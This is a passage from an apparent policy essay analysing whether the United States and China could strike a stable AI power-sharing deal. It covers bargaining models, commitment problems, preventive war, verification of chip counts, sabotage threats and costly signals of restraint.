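Washington might also not have to wait for the lead to grow. If Beijing were sure that tighter controls would raise the American odds to 90%, it should treat the odds as 90% today. So the leverage comes from Beijing's belief that the controls will last and work, and there are good reasons to doubt both. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, say that the United States and its allies have a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but that American companies have access to only about ten times as much as Chinese ones. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues blame the gap between those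 figures on approved sales, smuggling, loose supervision of chip factories and the renting of American chips through the cloud. They think that fixing these problems, stopping distillation and protecting models from theft could extend the lead to more than two years.

The United States has both loosened and tightened China's access to American AI technology. It has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology in November 2026. According to the same commentary, restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

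Controls could also help more directly, as something to trade for a concession. Friedman, otherwise a sceptic of grand bargains, thinks conditional relief from export controls could be worthwhile. But American negotiators have not offered it. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the United States kept chip controls out of the talks in September 2026, as McGuire recommends. As long as Washington refuses to trade the controls, they can influence a deal only by changing what each side expects to get without one.

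China can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that several large American chipmakers have earned more in China than at home, and that China controls about 70% of the global supply of rare earths, minerals that many electronics need. In the simpler model, Washington raised its share from 0.75 to 0.775 by making conflict costlier for both sides, but especially for China. If China responded by adding another 0.1 to the American cost, the American share would drop to 0.725, and the United States would have been better off not raising the costs in the first place.

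### Would China accept second place?

Critics of this strategy doubt that Beijing would sign an agreement that left it permanently behind. Friedman argues that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to China like "technologically enforced containment". Washington would be most likely to reject the concessions that would attract China, such as access to American research and time for Chinese companies to catch up. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to stronger ones under international supervision.

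This view has some historical support. The Chinese Communist Party describes the century before 1949 as one of humiliation by foreign powers with better technology, and it presents catching up as one of its main achievements. McGuire, who is on the opposite side of the policy debate, reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to the United States in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

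Beijing's public statements are consistent with this. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls, and China's foreign ministry responded by calling for cooperation and warning against confrontation, as *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026) reported. The research firm Omdia thinks Beijing sees American appeals to slow down as an attempt to secure an advantage, according to a short summary of a Guardian article in BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. In remarks quoted in *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), China's ambassador, Xie Feng, described the relationship as a race to catch up with one another and rejected the idea that one side must win. These statements are weak evidence of the least Beijing would accept, because diplomats would make them whatever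 their government's private position.

The model allows China to accept second place, since China would take 3 units rather than face a 90% chance of ending up with 1. To represent the objection, one has to add a minimum share that China would accept as a matter of status or principle. If China refused anything below 30%, the two could still agree until the American odds reached about 96%, or about 84% with square-root utility. If China insisted on half, the limit would be about 92%, or about 70% with square-root utility. So Chinese pride alone would probably not prevent a deal at moderate odds, but it could if American leaders were not very afraid of losing.

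China's confidence may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose Beijing believes that its industry and nuclear weapons guarantee it 4,000 of the 10,000 units whatever happens with AI. Washington believes it has a 90% chance of taking everything, so it will accept no fewer than 3,981 units. The two can still agree. But if Washington raises its estimate to 95%, it will want at least 6,310 units, and the two minimums will total 10,310, more than there are to divide. A larger lead would then make a deal impossible, unless it also weakened China's belief that it is guaranteed 4,000.

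Some opponents of export controls add that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but that the two countries lack trust. Supporters answer that the controls, in place since October 2022, have already damaged trust, and that lifting them now would give away the advantage without restoring trust. Both arguments are plausible, and there is little evidence on how much trust Washington could regain.

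### Would a secure leader still bargain?

The other objection concerns Washington. At a meeting with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump agreed to set up an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The model predicts this behavior from a leader who is confident of winning and not much worried about a catastrophe.

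Aschenbrenner expected the United States to set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a victorious United States would still care enough about safety to set one up. They say it also assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington could frighten or defeat a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. They add that even Americans could lose from an American monopoly on superintelligence, because it could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

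Fist and colleagues give a leader reason to bargain anyway, because its lead may not last. They warn that even a two-year lead would be fragile, because a rival could steal the best model. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may also be falling by a factor of ten or more each year, so dangerous capabilities would eventually spread to Chinese companies, and both governments would face the same risks. In the model, a leader who takes this seriously has lower odds than the size of its lead suggests, and therefore more to gain from a deal.

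The United States is probably not yet close to being so secure that it has no reason to bargain. Even with a 90% chance of staying ahead in AI, the previous section's estimates put p no higher than 0.82. At that level, the American share under Nash's rule is about 80%, more than four times what racing is worth to the United States. Tighter controls could therefore improve its terms considerably before removing its motive to sign. The margin is much smaller with square-root utility, under which the surplus at 80% is only 31%.

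Some agreements don't depend on which country is ahead and wouldn't change how the two divide power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a grand bargain on AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable", but supports narrow talks on extreme risks that neither government can contain alone, such as criminals or terrorists misusing AI. Both countries would gain from preventing an engineered pandemic, whichever had the better models.

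### If China catches up or takes the lead

A critic of *AI 2040*, the plan for a US–China agreement, objected that China might never fall far enough behind to want a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project conceded that this would weaken the case for expecting China to sign, but said it would make American interest in a deal more plausible. He wrote that, in general, "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". In the table above, the weaker side likewise gains by a far larger multiple at every uneven split.

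If China drew level and America's odds fell from 90% to 50%, the American share under Nash's rule would fall from 88% to 50%. The surplus would rise from 60% to 98%, and an even split, which is the easiest to explain to the public in both countries, would suit both governments. Failure to agree would also be most dangerous at parity if Anthropic is right that a close race makes companies careless. With even odds and a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth only 40 units to each side, so both countries would have the strongest reasons to agree.

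Even so, McGuire would not welcome parity. A narrower gap would let China use AI to threaten the United States, and McGuire thinks China would probably break any agreement it signed. The model, by contrast, assumes that any deal will hold.

If China pulled ahead and the American odds fell to 10%, the figures would reverse. The United States could expect about 12% of the pie, and racing would be worth only 2.5 units to it. American politicians would probably find that share as humiliating as Chinese leaders would in the opposite case, and Beijing would have little reason to hurry.

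China would also have its own technology to withhold. In July 2026, Beijing was already considering controls on model weights (the files that contain a trained model), training data and chip designs, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026). Chinese companies have let anyone download many of their models, but Anthropic says they now seem to be keeping their best ones private. An American company that had fallen behind might then be unable to catch up by studying Chinese models.

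China could be the stronger party without having better AI than the United States. If a lead in AI were unlikely to be decisive and Chinese industry had the advantage in a long contest, the American chance of winning could already be as low as 43%. The American share under Nash's rule would then also be about 43%, and the United States would have slightly more to gain from a deal than China.

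## Why a fast shift in power can prevent a deal

The shares calculated so far assume that both governments keep their promises. But if the United States won the race in Forethought's example, it could keep all 10,000 units, and China could do nothing about it. Chinese leaders can see this before they sign, so the promise of an even split has no value to them unless something forces the winner to keep it.

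A fast shift in power can prevent a deal by creating a commitment problem. This problem can also lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

Fearon points out that a declining state may have a reason to fight if it fears the peacetime terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Without ever attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans that destabilised Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in exchange for peace, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

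A fast shift in power can lead two governments to war even if they agree completely about their relative power and understand each other's motives.

### A model with two periods

Suppose the United States is the rising side and China the declining one. They have a pie of size 1 to divide now and another of size 1 later. The American chance of winning a fight is p1 now and p2 later. Unlike p, which already accounts for expected growth, this chance can follow a trend. If the two fight now, the winner takes both pies, and each side loses c per pie. The later pie counts d times as much as the first. Fighting now is therefore worth (1 − p1 − c)(1 + d) to China.

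If China does not fight, the most the United States can give it now is the whole first pie. Later, the United States is stronger and sets the terms. It offers China just enough to keep it from fighting then, which is 1 − p2 − c. So China will fight now if

(1 − p1 − c)(1 + d) > 1 + d(1 − p2 − c)

If p1 = 0.4, c = 0.05 and d = 1, fighting now is worth 1.10 to China. If the American chance of winning will rise to 0.95, China will get nothing from the second pie, so peace is worth at most 1.00 to China and it fights.

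Both countries would prefer some deals to a fight. If China got 60% of each pie, for example, it would have 1.20 and the United States 0.80, compared with 1.10 and 0.70 from a fight. But China knows that when the second pie arrives, the United States could take all of it instead of 40%.

If the American chance rises only to 0.7, peace is worth up to 1.25 to China and a deal is possible, but the United States would have to give China at least 85% of the first pie. A government winning the AI race would find it very hard to explain such a concession at home.

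The condition for war simplifies to d(p2 − p1) > p1 + c. The left side is what China loses later through its decline, and the right side is the most the United States can add to China's present share to make up for it. When the later pie matters much more than the first, present concessions cannot make up for even a small decline. With p1 still at 0.4 and c at 0.05, the table shows how high the later American chance can go before no deal is possible, and how much that limit depends on who would get the surplus in the later bargain.

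| Weight of the later pie (d) | United States takes the later surplus | The two split it equally | China takes the later surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In Forethought's example, the two countries control 20 units today and about 10,000 later, so the bottom row applies. Even if China could expect to keep the whole later surplus, a rise of just over ten points would rule out a deal.

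Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general version of this condition. A deal fails when power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next by more than the surplus from avoiding a fight. If war would permanently destroy 10% of the benefits and both states are very patient, a shift of about 11 percentage points in one round is enough. If war would destroy 20%, it takes 25 points. These figures let the declining side keep the surplus, as in the last column of the table. (In Fearon's original model, war has a one-off cost, which becomes negligible for patient states, so almost any shift leads to war.)

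The speed of the shift therefore affects whether China fights. Suppose the American chance of winning rises by 55 percentage points over eleven rounds, or 5 points per round. With 10% of the benefits at risk, China can accept a slightly smaller share each time and never has a good enough reason to fight. If the same rise happens within one round, China fights. An intelligence explosion could bring years' worth of military progress in less time than it usually takes to negotiate a treaty.

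This reasoning has some experimental support. *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), by the political scientist Dustin Tingley, describes a study in which paid participants divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. Inefficient outcomes were more common when the game was more likely to continue and the future therefore mattered more, as the model predicts. But the participants knew the rules of their game, and governments would have to guess how AI will change their strength.

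### When the deal itself shifts power

A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared Stalin might use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

AI chips are like those islands, because a country that gives them up has less power in the next negotiation. This doesn't have to prevent a deal. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the two sides never fight as long as small transfers cause only small changes in power. One side makes a series of demands, each just acceptable to the other. A deal can fail when a small transfer causes a large jump in power, as when a mountain pass changes hands. The United States could probably let China have another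 thousand chips without much risk, unless those chips gave China enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows where that threshold is.

An advantage from striking first has the same effect. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks and 50% if China attacks, and each side loses the equivalent of 5% of what is at stake by fighting. The United States won't refrain from attacking for less than a 65% share, and China won't for less than 45%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no division is stable, even though both sides would prefer many divisions to a war. A cyberattack that could disable the other side's data centres might create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, but even a smaller one leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

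Powell also notes that states may have a reason to fight even without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight once if it expects victory to end the expense. A permanent arms race in AI could be very expensive, so an agreement that divided the benefits but let the race continue might not last.

### Racing when failure would ruin both

The same lack of trust can keep two countries racing towards a technology that both consider dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to AGI in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would harm both sides equally. In this model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when the players deploy their AI.

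In a simplified example, the first country to deploy wins a prize worth 100, but there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. Letting the other country deploy first is worth −200, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same but there is no prize. So each country hurries to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters would not slow the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

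This depends on each country being sure that the other will deploy if it waits. If China thought there was only a 50% chance of that, it would lose 100 on average by waiting, compared with 120 by deploying. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance is below 60%. If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000, that threshold would rise to 96%. So a greater danger does encourage restraint, as long as each side has some doubt that the other will go ahead.

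Other models give more hopeful results because of their timing. In a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that adding existential risks to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's players are already racing and assume that their rival will continue. I think the hopeful models better describe two governments that have not yet committed to racing, but Tan's would become more realistic with each month of racing.

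In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma. Both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each will race only if it believes the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever it expected the other to do. Which description fits depends on the risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 5% instead of the 20% in the example, deploying would be worth 45 even to a country certain that its rival would hold back, and trust would no longer be enough to prevent a race.

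Sharing the prize would remove the incentive to deploy first. If the winner gave the loser half, deploying first and deploying second would both be worth −160 in the example. Tan recommends prize-sharing for this reason, along with making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. Liability would need a court with authority over both governments. Prize-sharing is a power-sharing deal, so it works only if the loser can rely on the winner to share.

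### Would either country attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Its supporters want the United States to win because they expect the technology to give the winner a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of such an advantage would also give China good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand the stakes, if Washington could keep the project secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. The supporters assume that governments understand the stakes, and such a large project would be hard to hide. That leaves a close race, which the United States could well lose.

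China would not want a full-scale nuclear war either. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. (Some strategists want to use the threat of such sabotage to deter both countries from trying to win.)

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried. In their study for RAND, an American policy research organisation, they consider three scenarios and rate the probability of war as low in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

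The two-period model suggests one reason for this. Suppose the United States has AGI and China does not. China's chance of winning a war is 5% now but will rise to 50% once it has AGI too, so the United States is now the declining side. With the same costs as before and equal weight on both periods, fighting at once is worth 1.80 to the United States, while peace is worth at most 1.45. The United States therefore gains at least 0.35 by fighting, whereas China gained only 0.10 in the earlier example, where it attacked to prevent an American monopoly. The monopolist gains more because it is much more likely to win.

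Others rate the danger higher. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, sees a significant risk of war, mostly because of commitment problems. *Demonstrating Restraint* says estimates "vary dramatically" and puts Burdette and colleagues' estimate at the low end.

Part of the disagreement is about what a rival would see. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, but they consider an attack much more likely if the other side's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show how capable its models are.

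Sarah Kreps, writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's abilities. Kreps therefore suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Such a race would help prevent wars that start by mistake, but its openness could make a preventive war more likely if one government learned that it was about to fall far behind.

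Confidence in the forecast matters as much as visibility. According to a RAND study quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because leaders who take powerful AI seriously may be more willing to attack.

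Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises that explored how people would respond to such evidence. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. An exercise is weak evidence of what leaders would do in a real crisis, but the result fits the theory. Karl Mueller adds in the Perry World House collection that a country could attack because it fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if no AI could make that possible.

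The last major disagreement is about nuclear weapons. Fearon, who developed the theory of preventive war used here, doubts that AGI would end the two countries' vulnerability to nuclear attack. In an essay for the same collection, he argues that a disarming strike would be too complex to rely on without realistic tests, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with a huge economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by making any war more destructive and by limiting how much the declining side stands to lose by waiting.

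Rendall and colleagues reply that governments have risked nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The RAND paper agrees that this could happen, but only if leaders believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war.

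### Why doubt makes peace easier

A government that launches a preventive attack is sure to face danger now, but the decline it wants to protect against may never come. The less sure it is of the decline, the less risk it should accept to prevent it.

Suppose China is considering a limited strike on American data centres. If the strike stays limited, it is worth as much to China as fighting in the two-period model. If it leads to nuclear war, China gets nothing in either period. The United States has a 0.4 chance of winning a war now, which will either rise to 0.95 or stay the same. The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war at which China would still do better by striking.

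| Chance that the shift comes | If the later pie counts the same as the first | If the later pie counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 83% |
| 90% | 4% | 74% |
| 50% | striking never pays | 38% |
| 30% | striking never pays | 20% |
| 10% | striking never pays | 2% |

These percentages assume that nuclear war is no worse for China than losing everything peacefully. Most governments would consider it much worse, so they would accept less risk. But the percentages also assume that the United States offers China the whole first pie to keep the peace, and a less generous offer would make a strike more attractive.

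*Demonstrating Restraint* lists several doubts that could hold an adversary back. The adversary may be unsure whether AI can give any country a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, or whether the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If China gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would put the chance of the outcome it feared at 12.5%. In the right-hand column, the highest risk of nuclear war China would accept would then be about 4%.

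An adversary may also expect the American advantage to be temporary. Suppose China is sure that the shift will come but expects to catch up halfway through the later period. If China weights both periods equally, peace is then worth up to 1.28 to it instead of 1.00, and China no longer gains by fighting. Graylin argues that no lead in software would last. If the Chinese government believes this, it is also a reason to think preventive war is unlikely.

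Doubt about which country will pull ahead has a similar effect. If each has an even chance of winning a war today and expects to be either much stronger or much weaker in a few years, neither has a reason to attack first. This protection weakens as the race goes on and one government learns it is losing. That government would then have little time to act, and the leading country's promise to share would be least believable.

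*Demonstrating Restraint* warns that even if an adversary trusts the current American government, it may expect a later one to become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. American sacrifices today may not reassure the adversary, because a state that planned to exploit its future power would also be willing to make them while it waited. Even a sum of money that is very large by today's standards might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

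## How a division could be made to hold

Governments keep many agreements that no court could enforce, because each side expects to need the other again. Game theorists describe this as a repeated game. In every round, each side receives R if both cooperate. A side that cheats receives a larger amount, T, in that round, but the other side then stops cooperating, and the cheater gets only P, which is less than R, in every later round. Let d be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with the current one. Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − d), and cheating is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation is therefore at least as good as cheating if

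d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 5, T = 8 and P = 2, d has to be at least 0.5. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year gives next year a weight of 0.9, so the other side could take six years to respond and still deter it.

The condition cannot hold when one act of cheating leaves the other side permanently unable to retaliate. Suppose the United States used superintelligent AI to disarm China and took all 10 units in every later round. P would then be 10, which is more than R, so cooperation would not be the better choice for the United States, however patient it was.

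But an attempt to take everything might fail. In Forethought's example, suppose success brings 10,000 units and failure leaves the cheater with 1. The table shows how likely success must be for a side to do better by cheating.

| Share under the deal | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 98.6% | 94% | 88% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 70% | 50% |
| 12% | 77% | 34% | 12% |

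A deal can hold even if cheating sometimes works, as long as both governments are afraid enough of cheating and failing. The side with the smaller share has more reason to cheat, but it is usually also less likely to succeed.

### Growing in step

Forethought suggests that the two countries could turn their deal back into a repeated game by growing in proportion to each other. Each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or tried to take more than its share. This works only if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

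Fast progress makes the second requirement hard to meet. Suppose the deal allows both sides to grow by 10% a month and one secretly grows by 40%. After three months it will be twice as strong as agreed, and after six months more than four times as strong. If a threefold advantage were decisive, the other side would have less than five months to find out and respond.

The two countries could gain time by agreeing to stay vulnerable to each other. Forethought points to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that neither superpower could safely strike first. A country that can still be badly hurt needs a much larger lead before it can break away. But Forethought concedes that balanced growth may be too fragile, because a country could develop the decisive technology in secret.

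### What inspectors can and cannot check

Most proposals for verification focus on computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives three reasons: large data centres are easier to detect than data or algorithms, governments can restrict access to chips, and inspectors can measure what the chips can do.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of large numbers of chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways of doing this:

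- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The three methods that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The three technical methods could give stronger assurance, but a state could probably get around them until researchers solve several open problems.

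*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Monitoring that could detect active deception is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because letting inspectors into data centres can often substitute for missing technology, although inspectors might also learn secrets.

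Researchers are working on ways to reduce the trust a division would require. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic entering and leaving a data centre's AI clusters, without a processor that both sides would have to trust. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Export controls could be used to test such methods before a treaty depends on them.

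Hidden data centres are the hardest part to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be to escape notice, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a state actively hides its chips, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

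Sales records narrow the search for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and they think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a more optimistic estimate by the AI Futures Project that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million untraced.

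A deal that divides computing power can withstand more cheating than a ban on large AI projects, unless a small secret site is enough to start an intelligence explosion. If the average chip is about as powerful as an H100, a secret site with 100,000 chips has roughly 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. That is a small violation of a deal that lets both countries keep millions of chips, but under a ban, the site could be the most powerful AI project in the world.

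Counting chips also misses improvements in algorithms. A country with 30% of the chips and algorithms ten times as efficient could do more than four times as much as a country with the other 70%. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The paper lists 28 possible ways to police research instead, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and AI systems that review code. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mostly because people and companies tend to obey the law.

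According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but there are severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. Under a treaty, the United States and China might then be able to verify how computing power is divided but have little check on military power, which determines whether either side can break the treaty.

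Verification also needs institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, wants Washington to help build a fully verifiable data centre and to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Friedman points out that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's initial declarations.

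### Threatening each other's AI projects

If inspectors found a violation, the other side would need some way to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose relying on sabotage. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

The rivals would begin with espionage. They could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the AI model's training, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, even without a treaty, because such projects are hard to protect. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

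They suggest several ways to make the threat more stable. Governments should make clear which actions would provoke which responses, agree not to fortify data centres, and build them far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give each side a reason to accept inspections, because they could show that a data centre was running ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues even mention joint off-switches. (*AI 2040* relies on a related threat to computing power.)

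This would help a division of power last by making a breakaway less likely to succeed. But sabotage by itself only blocks an attempt, whereas the table above assumes that a failed cheater loses nearly everything. If the only penalty were a ruined data centre, a rich country could keep trying. If each attempt had a 20% chance of escaping sabotage, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 89%. The injured side would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, such as the cheater's share under the deal.

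Sabotage could also start the war the deal was meant to prevent. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that experts disagree about whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without a full-scale war. The risk of a mistake is greater under a power-sharing deal than under a ban, because the deal allows both sides to build powerful AI and each has to distinguish permitted growth from an attempt to break away.

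Hendrycks and colleagues assume that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures support this only for large sites. In any case, Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. At best it would give the two countries time to build something more durable.

### Demonstrating restraint

The stronger country could instead try to convince the weaker one that it will not abuse its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, examines how the United States could do this if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. It draws on research into costly signals, which are actions that show a state's intentions or change its incentives because they require sacrifice.

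In the paper's model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. Its adversary sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the adversary does not attack, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it. The table shows what an aggressive government would then receive if dominance were worth 100 to it and the signal cost 120.

| Type of signal | Example | Result if it dominates | Result if it holds back |
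|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would be costly to break | −20 | 0 |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now, whatever happens later | −20 | −120 |
| Instalment cost | Payments it must make later, whatever it does | −20 | −120 |
| Reducible cost | A deposit it gets back if it holds back | −20 | 0 |

Sunk and instalment costs do not help, because an aggressive government would incur them and still be 100 better off by dominating. Tying hands and reducible costs can work, but only if the cost is larger than the gain from dominating.

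The shift in power makes it hard to find a penalty large enough to deter a side from breaking the agreement. In Forethought's example, everything the United States now owns is worth only 0.2% of what it could later gain by taking China's half.

A damaged reputation may not be enough of a deterrent either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited, and other states would have little leverage over a country that dominated them.

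The paper's most promising version of a deposit uses computing power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This solves the problem of when to return the deposit, because the United States could use the chips while they remained at risk. The stake would also grow if the United States kept placing a fixed share of its new chips abroad. The host would have to act before American forces could retake the chips, so the United States would need to strike both countries at once. I find this more convincing than a deposit of money, but it would require a superpower to give a smaller state power over part of its strength.

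Most models of signalling also assume that a government's aims stay the same, so they leave out the danger that a later American government will be more aggressive. To reduce that danger, *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests continuous diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. The wording of any law would matter, since one earlier bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, which might not include a quick attack by machines. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons are nearly ready.

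The paper concludes that restraint is hard to make credible if the adversary is sure that the United States will gain dominance and want to use it, but much easier under realistic uncertainty. Suppose that China would lose 30 units of value in a preventive war and 100 under American domination. It would attack only if it put the chance of domination above 30%. If China were nearly certain of domination, American signals would have to lower its estimate from near 100% to 30% or less. If its estimate started at 40%, modest measures might be enough.

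### AI systems that carry out the terms

A country could also try to make cheating impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such measures foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States could build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help attack another country no matter who gives the order.

Such a guarantee faces four main obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
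- An adversary would have to verify both the known systems and the absence of secret ones.
- Ordinary scientific research could still lead to a decisive weapon.
- A system that obeyed the rule might help to build a successor that did not.

The last obstacle is particularly awkward because a rule that every later generation of AI had to inherit would be very hard to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

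Active shields apply the same idea to weapons. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987 that weapons could have sensors and controls that let them fire only in response to an attack. These weapons would have to make up most of the arsenal, since a country could otherwise attack with the rest. Each side would also try to deceive the sensors, either to unlock its own weapons or to keep the other's locked. Restricting where a weapon can operate may be more reliable, because its sensors would have to detect only its location, not who started a war.

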